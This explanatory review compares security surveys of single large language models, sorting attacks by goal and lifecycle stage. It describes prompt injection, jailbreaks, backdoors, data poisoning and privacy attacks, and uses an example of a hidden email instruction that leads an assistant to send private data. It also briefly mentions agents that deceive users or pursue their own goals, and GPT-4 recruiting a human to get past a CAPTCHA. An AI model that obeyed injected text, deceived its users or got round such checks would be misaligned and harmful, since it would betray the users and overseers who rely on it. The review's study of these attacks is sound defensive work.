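# Security surveys of single large language models: attacks by lifecycle stage, and prevention versus detection defences

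## What is a security survey of a single-LLM system?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A single-LLM system is a product or service that runs on one such model, such as a chatbot or a tool that summarises documents. A security survey is a paper that collects and sorts published research on attacking and defending these systems, with few or no new experiments. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2024) covers attacks on both the security and the privacy of LLMs. *LLM Security* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) groups attacks by whether they happen during or after training, and defences by whether they prevent or detect an attack. Both surveys assume some knowledge of how a model is developed, because most attacks depend on who can access the model, its data or its inputs,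 and when.

### From raw text to a running model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into six stages, from data collection to updates after release, and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. Outsiders know little about how companies build the most advanced models. The development of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is easier to follow because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. Their paper, *Olmo 3*, also reports how long the work took for the larger version, which has 32 billion parameters.

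The work starts with data collection. The Olmo team gathered about nine trillion tokens of cleaned text, including web pages and a large set of academic PDFs, as the pool for the first round of training. A token is the unit of text a model reads and produces, usually a word or part of one. Anyone who can publish on the open web can indirectly influence a model at this stage, without access to the developer's machines. Developers filter out duplicates and harmful material, but *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can audit a collection of this size in full.

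Pre-training then turns the text into general ability through one exercise, next-word prediction (strictly, next-token prediction). In Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal's notation, the network takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every candidate that might follow:

$$f(\langle t_1, \dots, t_n\rangle) = \hat{p}_{t_{n+1}}$$

Training compares this estimate with the token that comes next in the text, then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its nodes. The gradient guides this adjustment by giving, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the prediction error would change if the weight moved slightly. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the first round of training covered 5.5 trillion tokens. Shorter rounds followed, first on material such as mathematics and code, then on long documents. The whole phase took about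 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips.

The people with access to pre-training are the developer's staff and, if the developer rents its computers, the provider's staff. Gradients ordinarily stay within this group. Federated learning is an exception because several parties train one model together by exchanging updates, though not their raw data. Whoever receives an update has information computed from another party's text.

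Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text competently but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, for a particular task or style of response. New people become involved at this stage. Some contribute examples, and a customer may give its data to an outside firm that has the chips and expertise to do the training. Wang and colleagues count that firm among the possible attackers because it can tamper with the model before returning it. The customer may also have started from a base model that a stranger uploaded to a public site, and that stranger had full control of the weights before the customer saw them.

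Alignment is the part of this later training that makes a model's outputs fit human preferences better, including the preference that it refuse certain requests. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns from their comparisons to score answers, and the first model is trained to produce answers that score well. Olmo 3 went through a related sequence over about nine days, training first on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, much of it on problems whose answers a program can check. The people who write the prompts or judge the answers have a small but direct influence on what the model will later refuse. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US government's standards institute, that attackers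 can later target these refusals.

How a model is deployed determines what outsiders can access. Ettinger and colleagues published the Olmo 3 weights for anyone to download. Many companies keep their weights private and offer access only through a website or a programming interface (API). The service usually includes more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other parts. The application's developer also writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's words, and chooses which filters and tools to connect.

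During inference, the trained model produces output from an input, and its weights do not change. The software joins the system prompt, the user's question and sometimes documents from a database or the web into one sequence of tokens, which the model extends one token at a time. The user controls one part of the sequence, and whoever wrote a retrieved web page controls another, perhaps without ever having used the service. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel.

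### Security and privacy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines information security as protection that provides confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011), confidentiality means keeping access and disclosure within authorised limits, and integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. Availability is timely and reliable access for those entitled to it. A language model loses confidentiality when private training text or secret weights leak, integrity when an attacker can steer its answers, and availability when an attacker slows or blocks it for everyone else.

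Privacy concerns what others can find out about a person. The statute's definition of confidentiality includes the means of protecting personal privacy, which makes privacy part of security. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to define the terms differently. Vassilev and colleagues observe that their field uses "privacy" for nearly everything that traditional security would call confidentiality, including the theft of a model's weights, which need not expose anyone's personal information. Das and colleagues distinguish security attacks, which aim to make the model malfunction, from privacy attacks, which aim to get information out of it.

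Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on the records of patients with one particular disease. An attacker who has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, can make the model give dangerous advice. This breaches security without leaking any patient records. Another attacker leaves the model unchanged and tests whether a certain person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If the test succeeds, the attacker learns that the person has the disease, although the model still answers questions as well as before. Wang and colleagues also use medical data to illustrate this danger.

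Cryptographic methods can keep training data secret from everyone involved in the computation, but Vassilev and colleagues stress that people who query the finished model may still be able to extract information about that data. Some attacks also don't fit neatly under either security or privacy. Das and colleagues illustrate a privacy attack with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety training. The output in their scenario includes email addresses and telephone numbers, but they also list harmful content among the attacker's goals, and harmful content does not by itself expose anyone's data.

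### Threat models

Claims that an attack works mean little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. Vassilev and colleagues list four goals for attacks on generative AI: breaching availability, breaching integrity, breaching privacy, and misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. They also describe the attacker's access, which may allow altering some of the training data, changing the weights, editing a document that the model will read, or only sending queries. Query access also varies, because some services return token probabilities and others return only text.

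Das and colleagues, for example, describe a backdoor scenario in which the attacker is a malicious developer who wants the model to produce inappropriate output. The developer can tamper with the training or fine-tuning data and can also insert the trigger into a harmless user's query. The attacker needs the first ability to plant the backdoor and the second to activate it. A backdoor's success rate therefore applies only to attackers who can do both, a much smaller group than the people with a chatbot account.

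The terms white-box and black-box usually describe an attacker's knowledge and access. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's weights and internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Wang and colleagues class attackers who download a public model as white-box and those who are customers of a hosted service as black-box. The same person can therefore be either, depending on how the developer released the model.

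Vassilev and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a white-box attacker also knows the training data. An attacker who has the weights but not the data falls into an intermediate class, "gray-box". By that definition, most attackers who download an open model are gray-box, though one who downloads Olmo 3, whose training data is public, comes much closer to white-box. The looser definition is more convenient for language models because developers often release weights but seldom release all the training data.

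A white-box test assumes the attacker has access to the model's weights, and researchers use it to find out how a system holds up in the worst case. A black-box test is closer to what an ordinary stranger could attempt, because it needs only the interface open to every user. A defence that has withstood only black-box tests may fail once the weights leak. A successful white-box attack is weak evidence of risk to a service whose weights are still secret, unless someone shows that the attack also works without access to them.

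### How surveys choose what to include

Surveys are secondary literature, meaning they report and organise findings that others published first. *ACM Computing Surveys*, which published the survey by Das and colleagues in 2025, describes its papers as "guided tours through the literature" for readers from other specialties. Survey writers have to choose which work to include. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, counted more than 11,354 works on attacks against machine learning on a single preprint site between 2021 and July 2024, and did not try to cover them all.

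*How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* (Myung, 2023) distinguishes two ways of choosing literature for a review. In a narrative review, an expert gives an overview of a topic from selected literature, without fixing or documenting the rules of selection. In a systematic review, researchers take a narrow question, search for studies by a stated method, and apply criteria set beforehand. Systematic reviews are best established in medicine. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) provides a 27-item checklist for reporting them. Among other things, reviewers should name every database they searched, give the full search strategy, state their criteria, and report how many people screened each record and whether they worked independently.

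LLM security has a few reviews of this sort. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) prints its search query, which returned 2,217 records from four databases. Removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts left 436 to read in full. The final set was 198 papers on attacks or defences, including 42 found by following citations. The search also found 81 earlier reviews of the field. For *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), two authors screened titles and abstracts independently, and a third settled disputes. The paper also reports how many of the 28 papers rejected at full-text review were excluded for each reason.

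Das and colleagues wrote something closer to a narrative survey, as did Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal. Neither introduction gives search terms, databases or inclusion rules. Das and colleagues do promise a "systematic analysis" of "representative" issues, and Moia and colleagues, in their table of related surveys, give them at least partial credit for a systematic review, so the field evidently uses the word "systematic" loosely. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) falls between a narrative survey and a systematic review. It starts from a set of known papers, follows the citations, and records the same fields for each representative paper, but states plainly that it does not aim to be exhaustive.

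A narrative survey may be enough for a reader who wants a map of known attacks, but it is weak evidence about quantities. If it cites ten papers on one attack and two on another, the difference may reflect the authors' interests, and someone may have tried an attack that it omits. Stated rules for selecting papers make such gaps easier to find, but applying them still takes judgement. Moia and colleagues dropped 106 papers for lacking substantial discussion, a decision they call subjective. Page and colleagues warn against using their checklist to grade a review's quality, since it covers only what the review's authors report.

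### Where the "single-LLM" label comes from

The label "single-LLM" comes from a paper on a different subject. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) reviews the security of systems in which several LLMs cooperate on one complex task. To show what earlier surveys had left out, it lists five under "Single-LLM Security" and four under "Multi-LLM Security". The first two of the five are by Das and colleagues and by Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, and neither uses "single-LLM" in its title or abstract.

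Liu and colleagues criticised the five older surveys because cooperating models bring risks of their own. One model's manipulated output can become the next model's input, and a single rogue model can corrupt the whole group's decision. The objection is fair, but Liu and colleagues also accept that each model in the group can still be jailbroken on its own, so the older surveys still apply to every member.

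A single-LLM system has only one model, but it is not necessarily simple. One of the five surveys, by Gan and colleagues, covers agents, which use an LLM to plan and to operate tools. The boundary between single-LLM and multi-LLM systems is less clear in commercial products. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes behind one chat window. Liu and colleagues count routing easy and hard queries to different models as a multi-LLM design. Users of such a service may be unable to tell which kind of system it is.

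## Which attacks do the surveys cover, and how do they group them?

Das and colleagues group seven types of attack by the attacker's goal rather than by method, which they call a goal-based approach. The attacker wants to cause a malfunction in a security attack and to obtain information in a privacy attack.

### Seven attacks under two goals

Das and colleagues group security attacks into prompt hacking and adversarial attacks. Prompt hacking uses crafted inputs to steer a model's output, and they divide it into jailbreaking and prompt injection. Prompt injection takes control of the output, typically by getting the model to disregard its earlier instructions. They also count prompt leaking as prompt injection, where the attacker obtains instructions that the application's developer meant to keep hidden. Adversarial attacks cover backdoors and data poisoning. Data poisoning corrupts the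 training data so that the model learns something false or harmful.

The privacy attacks are membership inference, gradient leakage and leakage of personally identifiable information (PII). Gradient leakage reconstructs private training text from the gradients that computers exchange during training. PII is data that can identify a person, either on its own, such as passport details, or in combination with other facts, such as a date of birth.

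The survey's tables of named attacks have 26 entries for security and 11 for privacy. Gradient leakage and membership inference have three entries each. Some entries do not concern LLMs. Nightshade, listed under data poisoning, targets image generators, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that researchers ran some of the privacy attacks only on smaller language models.

"Goal" describes some of these categories better than others. "PII leakage" is named for the information the attacker gets and "gradient leakage" for its source, so an attack that rebuilds a patient's address from shared gradients fits both. The PII entry also mentions a March 2023 incident in which ChatGPT exposed users' conversation histories and payment information, but this was caused by a software bug rather than an attack on the model. Das and colleagues include denial of service in their definition of security, but none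 of the seven types is an attack on availability.

Das and colleagues compare their survey with 22 earlier works, rating how fully each one discusses the seven attack types, from no discussion to extensive discussion. Ten of the earlier works discuss jailbreaking, eight prompt injection, eight data poisoning, seven backdoors, six membership inference, four gradient leakage and four PII leakage. None covers all seven, while Das and colleagues give their own survey the top rating for every type.

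Seven of the 22 works are purely experimental, so they concentrate on one or two attacks. Leaving them out does not change the pattern much. Of the 15 works that are at least partly surveys, eight discuss jailbreaking, three gradient leakage and three PII leakage. The individual ratings are less dependable. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) is rated "moderate" for gradient leakage, though its entry on extraction attacks only mentions gradient leakage in a list. It is rated "no discussion" for PII leakage, though the same entry warns that extracted training data may include personal information.

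### Other ways to divide the field

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, who sort attacks by timing, place backdoors, data poisoning and gradient leakage during training. Against a trained model they list jailbreaking, prompt injection, membership inference and four further attacks:

- Adversarial inputs are inputs altered to cause a wrong or unwanted output.
- Model inversion infers sensitive details of the training data from a model's outputs or internals.
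- Data extraction recovers text that the model has memorised.
- Embedding inversion recovers a text from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning inside the software.

That makes ten attacks, or eleven with prompt leaking, which they treat as a separate form of prompt hacking. Six of the seven types from Das and colleagues reappear by name. The seventh, PII leakage, has no entry of its own, but data extraction covers much of it. Most of the additions concern privacy. One example is embedding inversion, which threatens organisations that store their documents as embeddings. An attacker who obtains the embeddings and can query the service that produced them may be able to reconstruct the documents.

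Sorting attacks by timing instead of goal also puts some attacks with different goals in the same group. For example, gradient leakage now appears with backdoors, although gradient leakage steals information and backdoors change the model's behaviour. Sorting by timing makes it easier to see who had the opportunity to attack, but harder to see what the attack damages.

Yao and colleagues survey a broader range of work. They collected 281 papers through Google Scholar and divided them into "the good" (83 papers on using LLMs to improve security), "the bad" (54 on using LLMs to attack others) and "the ugly" (144 on weaknesses in the models and how to defend them). They conclude that LLMs do more good than harm to security, largely because the good group has more papers than the bad one, but those counts reflect what researchers chose to study.

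Yao and colleagues then divide the weaknesses into those inherent in an AI model and those that come from elsewhere. Their catalogue includes several items that the other two surveys omit or barely cover, among them denial of service, the exploitation of bias, and supply-chain weaknesses such as unsafe plugins. They classify prompt injection inconsistently, as non-inherent in their introduction and as inherent in a later section. Remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's server, is also hard to classify. They call it non-inherent, but they cite tests in which 16 of 51 applications were open to it through prompt injection, an attack route that involves both the model's handling of text and an ordinary software flaw.

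*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) groups threats into four categories: attacks through the prompt, attacks during training, misuse by criminals and others, and risks intrinsic to autonomous agents. The last category includes agents that deceive their users or pursue their own goals, which can happen without an outside attacker. The survey has no separate category for privacy attacks.

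*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these surveys. It covers the "full stack", meaning a model's whole life from data preparation to commercial use, with separate chapters on topics such as editing a model's knowledge after training. It deals with safety as well as security, so it includes toxic training data even if nobody put it there on purpose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report reviewing over 900 papers in the abstract, but over 800 in their list of contributions.

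They too compare themselves with earlier surveys, in a table that marks Das and colleagues and Yao and colleagues as covering only fine-tuning and deployment. This understates what both cover. Das and colleagues describe backdoors that enter through pre-training data, and Yao and colleagues discuss how developers clean that data. Such tables exist partly to justify a new survey, so a blank cell is weak evidence that the older one missed the subject.

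The table below shows where four of the surveys put the same attacks.

| Attack | Das and colleagues | Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal | Yao and colleagues | Li and Fung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors and data poisoning | Security: adversarial attacks | During training | Adversarial attacks | Training-time attacks |
| Jailbreaking | Security: prompt hacking | After training: prompt hacking | Instruction tuning attacks | A goal of attacks through the prompt |
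| Prompt injection | Security: prompt hacking | After training: prompt hacking | Instruction tuning attacks | The technique behind attacks through the prompt |
| Gradient leakage | Privacy | During training | Extraction attacks | No category |
| Membership inference | Privacy | After training | Inference attacks | No category |
| Training-data extraction | Privacy: PII leakage | After training: data extraction | Extraction attacks | No category |

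### The same words for different attacks

"Adversarial attack" is the most confusing term because the surveys use it in different ways. In image recognition research, an adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the model give a wrong answer. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal use "adversarial" in roughly this sense in their entry on adversarial inputs, but their introduction to training-time attacks uses "adversarial attacks" to mean tampering with training data. Yao and colleagues restrict "adversarial attacks" to data poisoning and backdoors.

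Das and colleagues combine the two meanings. They define an adversarial attack on an LLM as a deliberate manipulation of its inputs, and write the altered input as

$$x' = x + \eta$$

where $x$ is the original and $\eta$ is the small change. They describe the change in one place as noise added during testing and in another as something added to the training data. Their accompanying diagram shows a user who tells the model to ignore its previous prompt, which is prompt injection by their own definition. The subsections that follow are about backdoors and data poisoning. A reader who meets a success rate for "adversarial attacks" therefore has to find out whether the attacker could alter the training data or only type into a chat window.

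Yao and colleagues use "instruction tuning attacks" mostly for attacks, such as jailbreaking, on models that have already been fine-tuned on examples of instructions and good responses. The name can mislead in a similar way, because it suggests that the attacker tampers with those examples. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe attackers who slip poisoned instructions into the tuning data, but they group these attacks under backdoors.

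The surveys also disagree about how backdoors relate to data poisoning. Das and colleagues list them as separate types, as do Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, but in both surveys the categories overlap, because the poisoning entries include examples with trigger phrases. Li and Fung define a backdoor as targeted poisoning that ties a behaviour to a trigger. This definition is tidier but leaves out a case that Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal mention, in which the attacker plants the trigger by altering the model's weights.

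Das and colleagues list jailbreaking as a security attack, but call it "a privacy attack category" in their worked example. Sorting attacks by goal makes such inconsistencies likely, because one technique can serve several goals. They also say that jailbreaking and prompt injection often share the aim of obtaining sensitive information, which would make both privacy attacks under their own definition.

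"Extraction" has a different problem, since it can refer to the data or to the model. Model stealing means copying a model that someone else paid to train, and it chiefly harms the owner. Training-data extraction recovers memorised text, and may harm people who have never used the model. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal say early on that they do not cover model stealing, yet their entry on data extraction opens with an attacker who queries a model to build a close imitation of it, and only then turns to memorised text. A generous reader could reconcile the two, because the exclusion refers to stealing a model's parameters and the imitation copies only its behaviour, but a copy of a model still does not belong in an entry about data. Yao and colleagues avoid the contradiction by using "extraction attacks" for the theft of models, gradients and training data alike, but this makes the category so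 broad that its name no longer indicates who is harmed.

### Technique or objective?

Li and Fung call the taxonomies in earlier surveys "conceptually muddled and inaccurate". They object, for example, to listing prompt injection and jailbreaking as two kinds of attack, because they consider prompt injection a technique and jailbreaking an objective. Das and colleagues list the two this way, as do Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal.

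Prompt injection and jailbreaking can each happen without the other. For example, an email assistant might read a hostile message and follow instructions hidden in it to send the user's private data to a stranger. This is prompt injection, but the attacker may not have needed the model to say anything that its safety training forbids. An attacker can also jailbreak a model without prompt injection by using a backdoor planted during training to switch off its refusals, a possibility that Li and Fung themselves mention.

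Their own replacement is less convincing. They treat attacks on a trained model as forms of prompt injection, with jailbreaking and prompt leaking among the possible goals. One of these attacks, Weak-to-Strong, uses two small models to shift the probabilities from which a large model picks its next token. By their account it needs no complex prompt engineering, and it fits the category poorly because the attacker achieves a jailbreak without injecting anything into the prompt.

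Other authors define prompt injection more narrowly. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal formally define it as an attacker putting an instruction into data that an application was going to process for another purpose. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers, uses the term for untrusted input that hijacks an agent's behaviour. Under either definition, a user who talks a plain chatbot out of a refusal is not necessarily performing prompt injection, because the user's text was supposed to contain instructions.

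Listing prompt injection and jailbreaking separately can be useful, even though the categories overlap, because a defence against one may not work against the other. In the email example, the user is the victim of a third party's text, whereas in an ordinary jailbreak the user is the attacker. Marking retrieved text as untrusted may protect someone from a hostile email, but it does nothing about a user who wants the forbidden answer.

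Li and Fung are right that the two terms describe different things, and a more careful catalogue would record each attack's method and goal separately. Their own four categories do not separate method from goal. Two are defined by when the attack happens, one by what the attacker does with the model, and one by the type of system. A criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot to write phishing emails fits under both prompt attacks and misuse.

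### Risks between models

Liu and colleagues fault the older surveys for neglecting systems of cooperating models, and divide the risks into those within one LLM and those between LLMs. The risks within one LLM are jailbreaks and prompt injection, unexpected abilities, data leakage, and toxic or misaligned responses. The risks between LLMs are a larger attack surface, excessive privileges, insecure communication, manipulation of group decisions, and leakage of data from one model's context into another's.

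The leakage case is the clearest example of a problem that a single-model survey would miss. A model that plans maintenance queries another model about how a building is used, and receives data on individual users' energy consumption that it was not meant to have. Each model may comply with its own privacy policy while the exchange breaks the system-wide policy, so testing the models separately would not reveal the fault.

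Excessive privileges are a weaker example. Liu and colleagues illustrate them with GPT-4, which recruited a human worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. The example belongs with single agents because it involved only one model, and the risk came from the tools and services that model could reach. Connecting several models could still make such a risk worse.

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on multi-agent security and warn that researchers can easily mistake a failure in a multi-agent system for one caused by the interaction between agents. To tell these cases apart, they propose removing the interaction and running the comparison again. If the failure stays much the same, the system inherited it from a single agent. If it weakens, the interaction was amplifying it, and if it disappears,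 the combination of agents was creating it. Collusion needs a different comparison, because removing the relation between the agents also removes the collusion being studied.

Yang and colleagues also define multi-agent systems by interaction rather than by the number of models. Two agents that run on the same model count if they can influence each other through messages, shared memory, collective decisions or delegated actions. A single agent that routes queries among several models does not count, though Liu and colleagues treat routing as a multi-LLM design.

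Some failures pass the test. Yang and colleagues credit a study called *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks* with isolating a combination effect, because it compared single fragments of a prompt with the fragments together. Group decisions bring in problems that a lone model cannot have. A classical result in distributed computing guarantees agreement only when the number of faulty members, $f$, is less than a third of the group's size, $n$:

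$$f < \frac{n}{3}$$

The guarantee no longer applies when three of seven agents are malicious. Yang and colleagues identify eight recurring attack paths and describe the evidence for two of them as sparse: steering an agent's goals through its peers, and interfering with resources that the agents share.

Research on agents still deals mainly with agents working alone. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, reviewed 247 papers, 200 on single agents and 47 on multi-agent systems. The multi-agent share rose from about 10% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, then fell to 17% in the first four months of 2026. Prompt injection and tool hijacking dominate the literature. Ling and colleagues caution that such counts measure researchers' attention, and that a less popular topic may matter more in practice. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) likewise describes research on interactions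 between agents as exploratory and research on LLM-centred defences as well established, though this does not guarantee that those defences work.

The reviews of agents raise another objection to the older surveys that applies even to a single model. Ling and colleagues consider taxonomies organised only by attack names too shallow for agents, because harm spreads from step to step. An instruction hidden in a web page may distort an agent's plan, change its choice of tool and contaminate its memory before anything harmful happens, but the name "prompt injection" describes only how the attack began. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts attacks by the layer of the system they target and by how long they take to appear. In this classification, the most damaging threats are the slowest to appear, which a plain list of attack types would not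 show.

The older reviews are still needed, partly because the newer ones deliberately leave out much of the material they cover. *LLM agents security duality* excludes papers on LLM security that do not address the distinctive properties of agents. Ling and colleagues exclude general work on prompt injection that involves no agent, and privacy papers that bear only indirectly on agents. Yang and colleagues' comparison also requires knowing how one agent fails alone, so that the effect of interaction between agents can be identified. For attacks on the model itself, such as planting a backdoor in its training data or testing whether somebody's medical record was in that data, the surveys by Das and colleagues and by Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal remain more useful.

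## How does a lifecycle taxonomy sort attacks, and how many stages does it need?

A lifecycle taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen. Published schemes for LLMs have from two to 32 stages. The two-stage version goes back to research on spam filters and similar systems, which originally classified attacks by what the attacker can influence rather than by when they happen.

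### From influence to timing

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took as their main example an intrusion detector, a program that learns to tell hostile network traffic from normal traffic. Training selects the function $f$ that makes the smallest total error on a set of examples:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. A causative attack alters training by influencing $S$, so the detector may learn a different $f^*$. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and probes the detector, or analyses it offline, to learn, for example, which hostile traffic it already lets through.

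Barreno and colleagues also classify attacks by specificity and type of security violation. Specificity ranges from attacks on one chosen target to attacks where any error will do. The two types of violation are integrity, where hostile traffic passes as normal, and availability, where the detector makes so many mistakes that people can no longer use it.

None of these three axes sorts attacks by when they happen. Causative attacks usually come earlier than exploratory ones, but Barreno and colleagues also discuss online learners, which keep training while they run. An attacker who sends traffic to such a system can shape what it learns next, and Barreno and colleagues warn that a gradual attack of this kind may be difficult to detect.

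Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal distinguish causative from exploratory attacks by the attacker's influence over the training data. They add that causative attacks occur during training and exploratory attacks occur once a model is deployed. Their catalogue sorts attacks by this timing and marks whether each one threatens the model's integrity, the privacy of data, or both.

| Phase | Attack | Integrity | Privacy |
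|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Backdoor | Yes | |
| During training | Data poisoning | Yes | |
| During training | Gradient leakage | | Yes |
| On trained models | Adversarial input | Yes | |
| On trained models | Jailbreaking | Yes | Yes |
| On trained models | Prompt injection | Yes | Yes |
| On trained models | Model inversion | | Yes |
| On trained models | Data extraction | | Yes |
| On trained models | Membership inference | | Yes |
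| On trained models | Embedding inversion | | Yes |

Privacy has replaced availability as the second type of harm, so the table has no column for an attack that only makes a model slow or unusable.

Gradient leakage shows that an attack can happen during training without influencing it. The attacker reads gradients during training but need not alter the training set or the resulting model. Its timing places the attack in the training phase, but Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal also call it causative, which contradicts their own definition because the attacker has influenced nothing. It is closer to what Barreno and colleagues call exploratory. The label matters in practice because screening the training data for tampering does not stop someone who only reads the gradients.

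Two phases are also too few to separate the attacks the survey describes. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal mention triggers that enter during pre-training, poisoned instructions that crowd workers contribute to fine-tuning, and poisoning during alignment, but they put all three in the same half of the table. So a developer who wants to know whether the web crawl or the hired annotators are the weaker point has to search the individual entries.

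### What counts as a stage?

A common refinement is to split the period after training into two phases. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues, 2025) divides the lifecycle into training, inference and deployment. Inference covers what people can do through prompts. Deployment covers weaknesses in the connections between the model and the software around it, such as plug-ins and programming interfaces. Developers can seldom fix these weaknesses by changing the model alone. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same three phases and calls the last one "service deployment".

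De Maio and colleagues count 39 papers on the inference phase, 18 on training and 10 on deployment, and suggest that deployment may be a research gap. These figures are weak evidence about the field as a whole because the survey concentrates on threats that at least three of four earlier surveys left out. The most common topics in its sample are misuse and hallucination, and a model can hallucinate, or produce false statements, without an attacker.

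Schemes with similar labels may divide the lifecycle at different points. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) lists five phases: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. Its "pre-training" phase is the time before training begins, including data collection, whereas LLM developers use the word for the longest part of training itself. Its "post-training" phase runs from the end of training to deployment, when an attacker might tamper with the finished weights, but LLM developers commonly use the word for fine-tuning and alignment. A backdoor that enters through fine-tuning data could therefore be a training attack in one paper and a post-training attack in another.

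There is also no natural limit to how finely a lifecycle can be divided. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) splits fine-tuning alone into the periods before, during and after the weights change. This split is useful because a developer can try to make a model resistant to harmful fine-tuning in advance, but according to the paper, attacks made after tuning may get around that protection. The same reasoning would justify dividing almost any stage, so a taxonomy needs some rule for when to stop.

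### Dividing by who can attack

Wang and colleagues divide the lifecycle into five scenarios and ask who might be malicious in each. They consider training and inference alone too coarse for this. Their scenarios are pre-training, fine-tuning, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), deployment, and agents. In RAG, software looks up documents in a knowledge base and adds them to the model's prompt, without retraining the model. For the four scenarios before agents, the possible attackers are as follows:

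- In pre-training, contributors can slip harmful text into the data, developers can plant a backdoor before releasing a model, and users can download the model and attack it with full access to its weights.
- In fine-tuning, contributors can alter some of the examples but cannot touch the training process, while an outside firm that does the training can tamper with everything.
- In RAG, contributors can poison the knowledge base but cannot touch inference, while users can try to steal the documents through their prompts.
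- In deployment, users have only the service's interface and must work through inputs and outputs.

These scenarios sort attacks partly by the attacker's access, not strictly by time. Extracting training data from a downloaded public model appears under pre-training, even though the training is over, while doing the same through a hosted service appears under deployment. Listing the technique twice is useful because access affects what the owner can do about it. The operator of a hosted service can limit how many queries each customer sends, but nobody can limit queries to a copy on the attacker's own computer. Wang and colleagues discuss federated learning outside the main sequence of stages, although it is the usual setting for gradient leakage.

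*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, by Seyed Bagher Hashemi Natanzi and Bo Tang, has eight stages:

1. data collection
2. pre-training
3. alignment and other later training
4. packaging and the supply chain
5. retrieval and memory
6. prompting and inference
7. the use of tools by agents
8. deployment and maintenance

Packaging gets its own stage because a user can receive a harmful model even if its developer trained it properly. An attacker might change the weights, the code that loads them, or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

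Besides the lifecycle stage, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang record the attacker's access, the security objective at risk, the mechanism of the attack and the type of defence. They code access using ten capabilities, such as query access, write access to a retrieval collection, and insider access. The eight security objectives include confidentiality, integrity and availability, as well as accountability and "agency control", which means keeping a model within the user's intentions and its own permissions.

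This coding lets one attack have several values. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give the example of a hidden instruction that arrives in a poisoned document, makes the model reveal its system prompt, and then triggers a tool with excessive permissions. A list with only one name per attack would have to call this poisoning, prompt injection, prompt leaking or tool misuse. They also consider the word "poisoning" too vague on its own, because an attacker can poison training data, a retrieval collection, a tool's description or an assistant's stored memories, and each needs a different response.

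*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) has the most stages, with 32 in four layers: six in the data layer, nine in the model layer, five in the distribution layer and twelve in the application layer. Batzolis and colleagues argue that older schemes follow the engineers' workflow and so group activities with different security risks. They put a boundary wherever the potential attackers, the artefacts exposed to them (such as data sets, weights and configuration files) or their means of access change enough to alter the security concerns.

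Their worked example separates supervised fine-tuning from alignment. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from instructions paired with good responses, and the people who prepare those pairs could poison it. In alignment, the likely culprits are the people who rank alternative answers or train the reward model, a separate model that scores answers. A developer who suspects poisoning would check the written responses in the first case, and the rankings and reward model in the second. A developer using a scheme that merges the two stages would not know which of these to examine.

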